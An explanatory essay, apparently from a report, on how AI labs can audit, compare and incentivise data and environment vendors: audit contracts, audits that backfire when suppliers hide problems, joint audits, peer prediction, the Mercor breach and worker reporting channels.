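The lab can also use the supplier's choice of contract to decide whom to audit. In the running example, a supplier that chooses contract B has admitted skipping its review, so the lab only needs to check the reviews of suppliers that choose contract A. Suppose each audit costs $50,000 and takes place before payment, so that a supplier caught lying loses the whole price of about $1.0 million. If the lab audits three quarters of contract A suppliers, a liar has a 60 per cent chance of being caught. Its expected loss is $600,000, which equals what it saved by skipping the review.

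Contract B can therefore pay $0.4 million. Without audits, it would have to pay $0.99 million when the lab traces only one defect in 50. If a fifth of suppliers are risky, the lab saves an average of $118,000 per order and spends $30,000 on audits. Chen and Jeter (2008), in *The Role of Auditing in Buyer-Supplier Relations*, reach a similar result for long-term contracts in which buyers and suppliers share profits. In their model, random audits let the buyer avoid paying the supplier any information rent.

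If audits worked, the lab would be tempted to stop them, as with the inspections in Babich and Tang's model. It could guard against this by committing to an audit rate in advance.

### Auditing the work or paying for results

A lab could pay suppliers a bonus for good results instead of auditing them. *Value of Audit for Supply Chains with Hidden Action and Information*, by Nikoofal and Gümüş, compares the two approaches. In their model, the supplier is either reliable or unreliable, and can pay to improve its chance of success. The buyer sees whether production succeeds, but must pay for an audit to find out whether the supplier paid for the improvement.

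Suppose, in an invented example, that a sound environment is worth $200,000 to a lab. Testing costs a maker $10,000 and raises the chance that its environment is sound by 20 percentage points, from 70 to 90 per cent for a strong maker and from 50 to 70 per cent for a weak one. To make testing worthwhile, the lab must offer a bonus of $50,000 for a sound environment, since 20 per cent of $50,000 is $10,000. The lab can lower its fixed fee until the weak maker breaks even. But the strong maker would earn the bonus more often under the same contract, making $10,000 of extra profit on average.

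With an audit, the lab can pay the $10,000 directly to any maker that does the testing, so the strong maker no longer earns extra profit. If half the makers are strong, the lab saves an average of $5,000 per environment, so the audit is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Audits can also make more testing affordable. If testing cost $25,000, it would still be worth paying for, because a 20-point improvement is worth $40,000 to the lab. But under payment by results, the bonus needed to make weak makers test would give strong makers $25,000 of extra profit, so the lab would do better to let weak makers skip testing. With an audit, the lab can have every maker test, and it gains an average of $7,500 per environment before paying for the audit.

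Nikoofal and Gümüş find that the audit loses its value as the two kinds of supplier become equally reliable, because the reliable one then has no advantage to exploit. The reliable supplier earns the rent in their model, as in Yang and colleagues' model, but not in the lab's running example.

Labs have another reason to audit the work because they often can't tell whether a component is sound. But Nikoofal and Gümüş's model assumes the audit is always right, and they expect errors to reduce the audit's advantage. They don't consider a supplier that spends money to fool the auditor.

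### When more auditing reduces care

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies a supplier that can pass an audit by preventing harm or by hiding its problems, and that chooses how much to spend on each.

The following example uses invented figures and a simple version of their model. A supplier stands to lose $1 million if it fails an audit. It chooses x, the chance that its work is sound, and h, the chance that it could fool an auditor if the work is not sound. The lab audits with probability a, so the supplier fails with probability a(1 − x)(1 − h). If care costs 0.625x² and hiding costs 0.5h², both in millions of dollars, the supplier chooses x and h to maximise

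1 − a(1 − x)(1 − h) − 0.625x² − 0.5h²

The table shows its best choices, and how often the lab ends up accepting unsound work.

| Chance of an audit (a) | Chance that work is sound (x) | Chance that hiding would succeed (h) | Orders that are unsound and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 21% | 68% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 52% |
| 75% | 27% | 55% | 48% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 59% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

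More audits lead to more care at first, but they also lead to more hiding, and a supplier that can probably fool the auditor gains less from sound work. The benefit of a little more care is proportional to a(1 − h), which falls once hiding grows faster than auditing. At an audit rate of 100 per cent, the supplier spends $500,000 on hiding and nothing on care, and passes every audit.

Plambeck and Taylor call the point at which this happens the backfiring condition. If C(h) is the cost of hiding, the condition is

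(1 − h)C″(h) < C′(h)

where C′ is the cost of a little more hiding and C″ is how quickly that cost rises. In the example, the condition holds when h is above 50 per cent. The version published in 2016, also called *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer’s Audit*, gives a simpler sufficient condition: auditing backfires if the supplier is likely to hide its problems successfully. A lab can use this version without knowing what hiding costs.

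Publicising bad audits or lending suppliers money can also backfire under the same condition. In the example, if audits happen 75 per cent of the time, raising the loss from a failed audit from $1 million to $1.2 million affects the supplier in the same way as raising the audit rate to 90 per cent. The chance of sound work falls from 27 to 20 per cent.

Penalties for the harm itself can also reduce suppliers' care, because a buyer that collects a penalty when something goes wrong has less reason to audit. In one numerical example from the paper, such a penalty lowers the buyer's auditing effort from 62 to 38 per cent and the chance that the supplier is safe from 36 to 28 per cent. The lab's clawback could have the same effect, because it compensates the lab for a defect that an audit might have prevented.

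When the backfiring condition holds, paying the supplier less makes it more careful, because it has less to lose by failing the audit and so spends less on hiding. In the example with 90 per cent audits, reducing the supplier's potential loss to about $830,000 raises the chance of sound work from 20 to 27 per cent. A buyer can also promise in advance to audit less, or reduce the supplier's margin by requiring it to pay its workers more.

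A lab should be cautious about cutting prices, though, because contract A already leaves the safe supplier no profit. The prospect of future profit can also make a supplier more honest when its lies are likely to be discovered, but more deceptive when they are easy to hide.

Raising the cost of hiding works better in this example. A 25 per cent increase would raise the chance of sound work with 90 per cent audits from 20 to 42 per cent. A lab might raise that cost by requiring logs that the supplier cannot edit. But even this can fail in some versions of the model, depending on how the measure changes the cost of hiding.

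### Signs that suppliers are hiding problems

A lab can estimate how often hiding succeeds by auditing some suppliers a second time, unannounced and much more thoroughly. Suppose the lab repeats 20 audits this way and finds eight careless suppliers, five of which passed the first time. That suggests a careless supplier has a 63 per cent chance of passing the first audit, which would be in the backfiring range of the example. But with only eight cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. Some of the five may also have hidden nothing and passed because the first auditor was careless.

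Other signs are easier to look for. If suppliers that passed their audits deliver as many faulty graders as those that failed, the audits aren't measuring care. It is also suspicious if results cluster just above the pass mark, or if suppliers do much better in announced audits than in unannounced ones.

If these signs appear, the lab should improve its audits before adding more, because ten thorough audits may do more good than 50 that any supplier can pass with a week's notice.

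### Joint audits

Several labs that buy from the same vendor could share the work of auditing it. In *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018) study two buyers with one supplier. In a joint audit, the buyers pay for one audit together, and both reject the supplier if it fails. In a shared audit, each buyer does its own audit and tells the other the result, and both reject the supplier if it fails either one.

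In this example, five labs each have a $1.0 million order with the same vendor. An audit costs $50,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of catching a skipped review. The next table compares three arrangements, each of which costs the five labs a combined $50,000 on average.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one lab catches the vendor | Vendor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab audits with a 20% chance and acts alone | 58% | $0.8 million |
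| Each lab audits with a 20% chance and all act on any failure | 58% | $2.9 million |
| All five labs pay for one certain audit and act on it | 80% | $4.0 million |

Caro and colleagues find that, at a given price, joint audits make the supplier comply more and raise the buyers' profits, but lower the supplier's. If non-compliance would do the buyers enough damage, they can compensate the supplier and still gain. Shared audits have similar but smaller benefits, under narrower conditions.

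The model was inspired by two agreements that clothing companies made after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. One of them, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, was signed by 166 companies from 20 countries and aimed to improve safety at 1,800 factories.

AI labs might find it harder to cooperate, because a list of the environments a lab buys would reveal what it is training its models to do. But they could share audit findings on whether a vendor keeps genuine consent records, pays the reviewers it claims to employ and protects its systems, without revealing prices or orders. The independent reviewer suggested earlier for confidential disclosures could also do these audits. Labs would need legal advice before agreeing to reject a vendor together, because competition law restricts joint boycotts.

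Collective penalties have drawbacks. According to a Georgia Tech summary of research on supplier transparency, naming suppliers that failed an audit may also put off responsible ones that aren't sure they would pass. Caro and colleagues' model also leaves out the danger Plambeck and Taylor describe, that suppliers will deceive auditors, and a vendor that could lose five customers at once has more reason to do that than a vendor that could lose only one.

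### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Suppliers often hire their own auditors and show customers the certificate. An auditor that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, at an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so these auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

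For the other plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

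The researchers also measured the old system's accuracy by repeating some readings at plants that had chosen their own auditors. Of the auditors' readings, 29 per cent falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated readings showed that 59 per cent were. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

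The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors taking part.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where the consequences were serious. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was only slightly over.

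The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

A group of labs could set up a similar system for data vendors, with a common fund and randomly assigned auditors. If each audit cost $50,000, repeating a fifth of them would add an average of $10,000 per audit. But repeat audits would catch lazy or corrupt auditors more reliably than skilled forgers, because a second auditor would see the same forged consent form as the first, rather than taking a new measurement as an engineer can with chimney smoke.

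### Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 shows that a lab's risks can extend well beyond its direct supplier. Mercor said the attack was linked to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to different AI models. According to Futurism, TechCrunch saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data. It included material that referred to Mercor's internal messages, and videos that appeared to show workers talking to the company's AI systems.

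Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated a data breach at the company, Futurism reports, citing Wired. Mercor hired outside forensic experts and said it was informing the people affected, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). It also said it had acted quickly and that the breach had affected several other companies. Contractors sued, and Mercor strongly disputes their claims.

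LiteLLM had obtained security certificates through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies show that they meet security standards. In 2026, Delve faced allegations that its customers had received certificates without real checks. Delve denied them. Mercor says it was not a Delve customer. If so, the allegations don't concern Mercor's own certificates. Better checks on LiteLLM might not have prevented the attack, because even a certificate based on real checks describes a company's procedures during a past period, and attackers may find a way around those procedures.

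A lab that accepts certificates should find out who did the audit, who paid for it and which systems it covered. It could also ask the auditor for evidence behind a few randomly chosen findings, such as the date of a test and the name of the person who ran it. The lab also needs a list of the outside software its vendors use, because a lab that relied only on Mercor's certificates would have learned nothing about LiteLLM's security.

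### Whether a lab's checks make suppliers less careful

A supplier may do less to prevent mistakes if it expects the lab to catch them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar problem between a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety rule imposed only on the second company can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

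One of the researchers explains the result in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). A weak rule, meaning one that requires no more safety than the companies would have reached without it, still matters because the developer now knows that the other company must make up any shortfall.

The same could happen between a data vendor and a lab, with the vendor in the developer's position. Suppose the vendor contributes 60 points of safety and the lab adds 20, for a total of 80. If the vendor cut its contribution to 30, the lab would still add only 20, and the vendor would lose business because the product, at 50, would be so unsafe. If a law then requires the lab to reach at least 70, the vendor can cut its contribution to 30 and leave the lab to add 40. Total safety falls from 80 to 70, even though the lab contributes twice as much.

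The researchers find that suitable requirements for both companies can avoid this, and in some cases leave both better off. Each can invest in safety knowing that the other has to do its share. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. For a lab, it suggests setting a minimum level of testing for the vendor as well as for itself.

The effect of a lab's checks also depends on whether it charges suppliers for the defects it finds. In the running example, the lab traces half of all defects and the clawback is $2 million, so the review saves a supplier an average of $250,000 in clawbacks. Suppose the lab adds a check that finds 60 per cent of defects before training. If the lab repairs these without charging the supplier, only the other 40 per cent can lead to a clawback, and the average saving falls to $100,000. If it charges the full clawback for every defect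 the check finds, the average saving rises to $400,000.

A court might not enforce a $2 million charge for a defect that the lab fixed for $0.3 million. If the lab could recover only the repair cost for defects it found early, the review would save the supplier $145,000, still less than it saved before the lab added its check. The lab would then need to give the supplier another reason to do the review, such as a holdback that depends on the review logs.

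## Comparing reports from suppliers and their workers

A lab that can't verify any single report can still learn something by comparing several. Even if a supplier can fool an auditor, other people may know the truth. For example, two vendors may have bought text from the same broker, and dozens of contractors may know whether anyone reviewed their work.

### Paying for reports that match

Suppose a lab buys 200 tasks from one environment maker and pays two other makers to report whether each task's grader is safe or bad. Peer prediction, a method Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed for such cases in 2005, pays each of the two according to how its reports compare with the other's.

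The simplest version, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, pays reviewers for the share of questions on which they agree. Suppose 20 per cent of the tasks are bad and each reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Honest reviewers then agree on 82 per cent of tasks. But two reviewers that never open a task and always answer "safe" agree on every task, so the rule pays them the maximum.

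Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this problem in 2013 by using several tasks at once. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends their rule. A reviewer gains a point if its answer on a shared task matches the other reviewer's. It loses a point if its answer on a second task matches the other reviewer's answer on a third. Neither reviewer knows which tasks the lab will use for which purpose.

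An honest reviewer in the example answers "bad" 26 per cent of the time. Two honest reviewers therefore give the same answer on different tasks with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or about 62 per cent. Their average score is

0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20

If both reviewers always answer "safe", they gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score 0. Random guesses also score 0 on average. If reviewers base their answers only on what they found in the task, answering truthfully scores at least as high as any other strategy.

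Questions with more than two answers are harder. Two careful reviewers might have to choose between "licensed", "licence expired" and "no licence", and could easily disagree over which of the last two applies. Shnayder and colleagues' version gives a point for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict. The lab has to know which pairs those are, or estimate them from many tasks.

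### Collusion and shared sources

Two reviewers could secretly agree to answer "bad" whenever a task's title has an even number of letters. If that splits the tasks evenly, their answers always match on the same task and match half the time on different tasks. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice the honest score, without testing anything. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggested in 2016 that buyers check a random share of the reports against the truth.

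Adding a few checks to the matching rule is not enough to deter collusion. If the lab tests 5 per cent of the tasks itself and scores those answers against its own results, it would have to count each tested task about 22 times as heavily as the others to make honesty pay as well as collusion. It would do better to pay only for the tasks it tests, because reviewers would then gain nothing by colluding.

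Using more reviewers also helps. If the lab has ten and compares each with another chosen at random, it will rarely match a colluding pair. A colluding group would need at least five members to score higher than if everyone were honest. Few specialised markets have ten suppliers, though.

Experiments differ on how often people collude. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction in 2014 with online workers in a repeated game. Many workers paid this way settled on uninformative answers, while most workers paid a flat amount told the truth. Shnayder and colleagues cite another experiment in which this wasn't a problem, perhaps because it offered so many possible answers that coordinating was difficult. Firms that sell data have more money at stake than the workers in these experiments, and more time to work out the payment rule.

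Two reviewers can also give matching reports unintentionally. If both repeat what the same subcontractor told them, and the subcontractor is right 90 per cent of the time, they score about 0.38, almost twice the score of two reviewers who ran their own tests. Even vendors with officially separate workforces may share workers. taz's *Ausbeutung in der Tech-Branche* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance data workers, and for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. A person who bought accounts on two platforms could supply both of the reports being compared.

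Rare risks are a further problem. If a share p of tasks is bad and each reviewer is right with probability q, the average honest score is

2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)²

Suppose it costs a reviewer $10 to test a task. The lab must pay at least $49 per point to make testing worthwhile if 20 per cent of tasks are bad, and about $790 per point if 1 per cent are. If 250 records in a million are poisoned, it would have to pay about $31,000 per point.

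The method also assumes that reviewers care only about the payment for their reports. At $100 a point, an honest reviewer of 200 tasks earns about $4,100. A competitor that could win a $1 million order by condemning the tasks would give up the $4,100.

### Paying for data that agrees with other data

A lab can apply the same idea to the data itself. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) consider a buyer that has no test set and pays each provider according to how much its data reveals about the other providers' data. If the others are honest, a provider that alters its data can only make it less informative about theirs.

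The buyer wants to learn some unknown fact θ. After seeing a dataset D₁, it gives each possible value of θ a probability p(θ|D₁). The score for two datasets is

log Σ p(θ|D₁) p(θ|D₂) / p(θ)

where the sum covers every possible value of θ and p(θ) is its probability before any data arrives. Suppose a lab wants to know which of two writing styles users prefer and at first thinks either equally likely. Each honest vendor's survey points to the right style 80 per cent of the time. The score is log 1.36 = 0.31 when two surveys agree and log 0.64 = −0.45 when they disagree.

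Chen and colleagues rescale the scores so that no payment is negative. If the highest payment is $10,000, a vendor in this example receives that amount when the surveys agree and nothing when they disagree. Two honest surveys agree 68 per cent of the time, so an honest vendor earns $6,800 on average. A vendor that invents its survey matches the other survey half the time and earns $5,000 on average. A vendor therefore gains from collecting real data only if doing so costs less than $1,800. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people with no data can profit from their method, especially if they open several accounts.

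To use the method, a lab has to verify who each provider is, so that nobody gets paid twice. It also needs a model of how the data arose that everyone accepts, and nobody has one for the varied text used to train a language model. The datasets must be independent apart from their connection to θ, and those of two vendors that bought from the same broker wouldn't be. Even if these conditions hold, the method guarantees only that a provider can't gain by lying if the others are honest, and some lies may cost it nothing. Like Hu and colleagues' check for noisy data, it can't reveal missing consent. Chen and colleagues describe their results as mainly theoretical.

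### Cheaper comparisons

A lab can learn a good deal without a special payment rule, for example by hiding the same 100 yes-or-no items in its orders to two vendors. If each vendor is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 items. An expert who reads only those items will find about 18 of the vendors' roughly 20 combined errors. At $50 an item, the duplicates cost $5,000.

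This doesn't work if both vendors' workers copy from the same chatbot, because they will make the same mistakes. So the lab should also include some questions that need written answers, where nearly identical wording would reveal the copying.

For environments, the lab could order the same task from two makers and run one model on both versions. If the model earns full marks in 70 per cent of its attempts at one version and 20 per cent at the other, a person should read the successful attempts, because one grader may be too lenient or the other too strict.

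The lab can also search for records that two vendors both happened to sell it and compare what each said about their origin. If one says its contractors wrote a text and the other says it licensed the text from a publisher, at least one is wrong. But the two vendors may have bought the same records legitimately, so an overlap alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

The lab could also ask vendors about a broker or subcontractor they know. How the lab should interpret a vendor's answer depends on what the vendor stands to gain from it. Suppose one broker in five sells unlicensed text, and the lab asks two vendors about one broker. The first vendor competes with the broker's customers and likes to make them look bad. The second buys from the broker, so accusing it would cast doubt on the vendor's own data. The figures in the first two columns of the table are invented, and the rest follow from them.

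| Vendor asked | Accuses a bad broker | Accuses a sound broker | Chance broker is bad if accused | Chance broker is bad if not accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competes with the broker's customers | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Buys from the broker | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

An accusation against the broker is far more convincing from the vendor, which loses by making it, than from the competitor. The competitor's silence is better evidence than the vendor's that the broker is sound, because the competitor would gain by accusing it. Whichever company makes an accusation, the lab should ask for something it can check, such as an invoice or the name of a website, before acting on it.

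### What workers can see

Workers are usually the first to see shortcuts. A contractor knows whether she pasted in a chatbot's answer, how long she spent on each item and whether her manager told her to hurry. But vendors often divide projects so that nobody sees the whole. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker, Tasha Kozak, who writes prompts based on fictional cases for Mercor. Her team has 40 contractors, a second team reviews the AI's answers and a third adds information. Someone in her position could report that colleagues copied their prompts, but might not know whether the reviewers did their job.

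Contractors may not know which lab to contact. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor does not tell its contractors whose AI they are training.

Recent legal disputes show the same limits. By April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven proposed or filed class actions after its data breach, PYMNTS reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims. A contractor could know first-hand that monitoring software ran on her computer, or that she uploaded a document belonging to a former employer. She would be much less likely to know what Mercor sent to its clients or what they trained on.

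In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Outlier, which uses more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements, according to *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Workers would notice the repeated face checks that noyb also describes, but probably not the trackers. Finding the trackers took a technical analysis, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026).

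In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate. It says that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, and that workers consent to its practices. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

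The bonuses workers described would interest a lab more than the trackers. Thomas Le Bonniec of the research group DiPLab, citing interviews with workers, told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes for each task. That may be plenty for a simple comparison of two answers, but if a vendor had promised a lab 15 minutes of expert work on every item, such a bonus would give the lab good reason to check.

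### Confidentiality and the fear of losing work

Many people who see problems believe they are not allowed to talk about them. Chris Gray moderated Facebook content in Dublin for CPL, an outsourcing firm, in 2017 and 2018. He told Equal Times, in *Content moderation is what a 21st century hazardous job looks like*, that CPL had drummed the confidentiality agreement into him so much that he did not discuss the work even with his wife. Content moderation is a different trade, but it is outsourced in a similar way. Workers may also have given up legal rights. SOMO cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

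Labs are partly responsible for this silence, because they want vendors to keep the labs' training plans secret and vendors pass that duty on to their workers. American trade-secrets law protects a person who discloses secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't extend that protection to telling a customer that a grader is faulty.

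A vendor can also punish a freelancer without dismissing her by no longer offering her tasks, and she might never be able to prove why. Monitoring adds to the risk. According to Centrum.cz, Outlier's terms of August 2026 allow a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and warn that the images may include private messages. Scale AI says this happens only during work sessions in which the worker has agreed to share the screen. A worker who wants to report a problem is still safer using another device.

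A worker who suspects a vendor of deceiving a lab needs someone outside the vendor to tell, so vendors' own helplines aren't enough. Scale AI told AFP that it offers workers an anonymous support hotline, which may well help people upset by disturbing material.

### A protected channel

A lab could require such a channel in its contracts. The following terms are a proposal:

- The vendor tells every worker, in writing, that confidentiality terms do not prevent reports to a named independent recipient about the subjects in the disclosure schedule.
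- The recipient serves several labs and identifies projects by a code, so that workers don't need to know who the customer is.
- It passes on the problem without the worker's name, and without other customers' secrets.
- The vendor may not punish anyone for reporting, and puts the same terms in its subcontracts.

Anonymity gives a worker little protection when only three people could have known about a problem. A lab that already audits vendors at random can wait and include the vendor in the next round, so that the audit doesn't expose the person who reported the problem. Waiting makes less sense if the lab suspects a backdoor, because it should then stop using the component at once.

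The lab can estimate how common a sensitive habit is without learning which workers have it. Warner proposed a method for this, called randomised response, in 1965. In a later version, each worker privately tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she truthfully answers whether she has submitted a chatbot's work as her own. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that a particular worker has done so. If 600 of 1,000 workers say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin, which leaves about 100 of the 500 who answered the question. The estimate is 20 per cent, give or take six percentage points. Its accuracy still depends on workers trusting the method enough to follow the rules.

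A reporting channel for workers could make a large difference in the running example, where the risky supplier saves $600,000 by skipping its review. If 30 workers know about the skipped review and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. If the lab could confirm every report, a holdback of about $764,000 would, on average, cancel the supplier's saving. If only five workers know, the chance of a report falls to 23 per cent, so a dishonest supplier has a reason to tell fewer people. Workers' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because the same threat can silence all of them. Still, a supplier that expects a worker to report a defect has more reason to report it first and claim the reduced charge.

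### Rewards for workers

Protection may not be enough for someone who expects to lose her income. A contractor who earns $2,000 a week and hopes for another 26 weeks of work has $52,000 at risk. If she is certain to lose the job and the lab confirms only half of true reports, the reward has to be at least $104,000 to make up for the lost income. In the running example, the lab could pay her 15 per cent of the $750,000 holdback that the supplier forfeits, or $112,500.

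American law already offers rewards on this scale. Under the False Claims Act, people who sue on the government's behalf over fraud can usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

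Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos provided more direct evidence in 2021 from confidential records of lawsuits under the Act. Larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements, which suggests the extra cases were not mainly weak ones.

Internal reporting channels also seem to help. Stubben and Welch examined internal reports from about 1,000 American listed companies and found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer government fines and lawsuits. But better-run companies may encourage more reporting, so the channels themselves may not be the cause.

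Rewards also attract worthless reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about securities fraud, received about 25,000 in the year to September 2024, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. A contractor in a dispute over pay might exaggerate, and a large reward could tempt someone to plant a defect and then report it. The lab should therefore pay only after confirming a report, and refuse to pay anyone who caused the problem. It should also be slower to pay for reports of a planted exploit, which one person can create alone, than for reports of a skipped review, which it can check with other workers and against payroll records.
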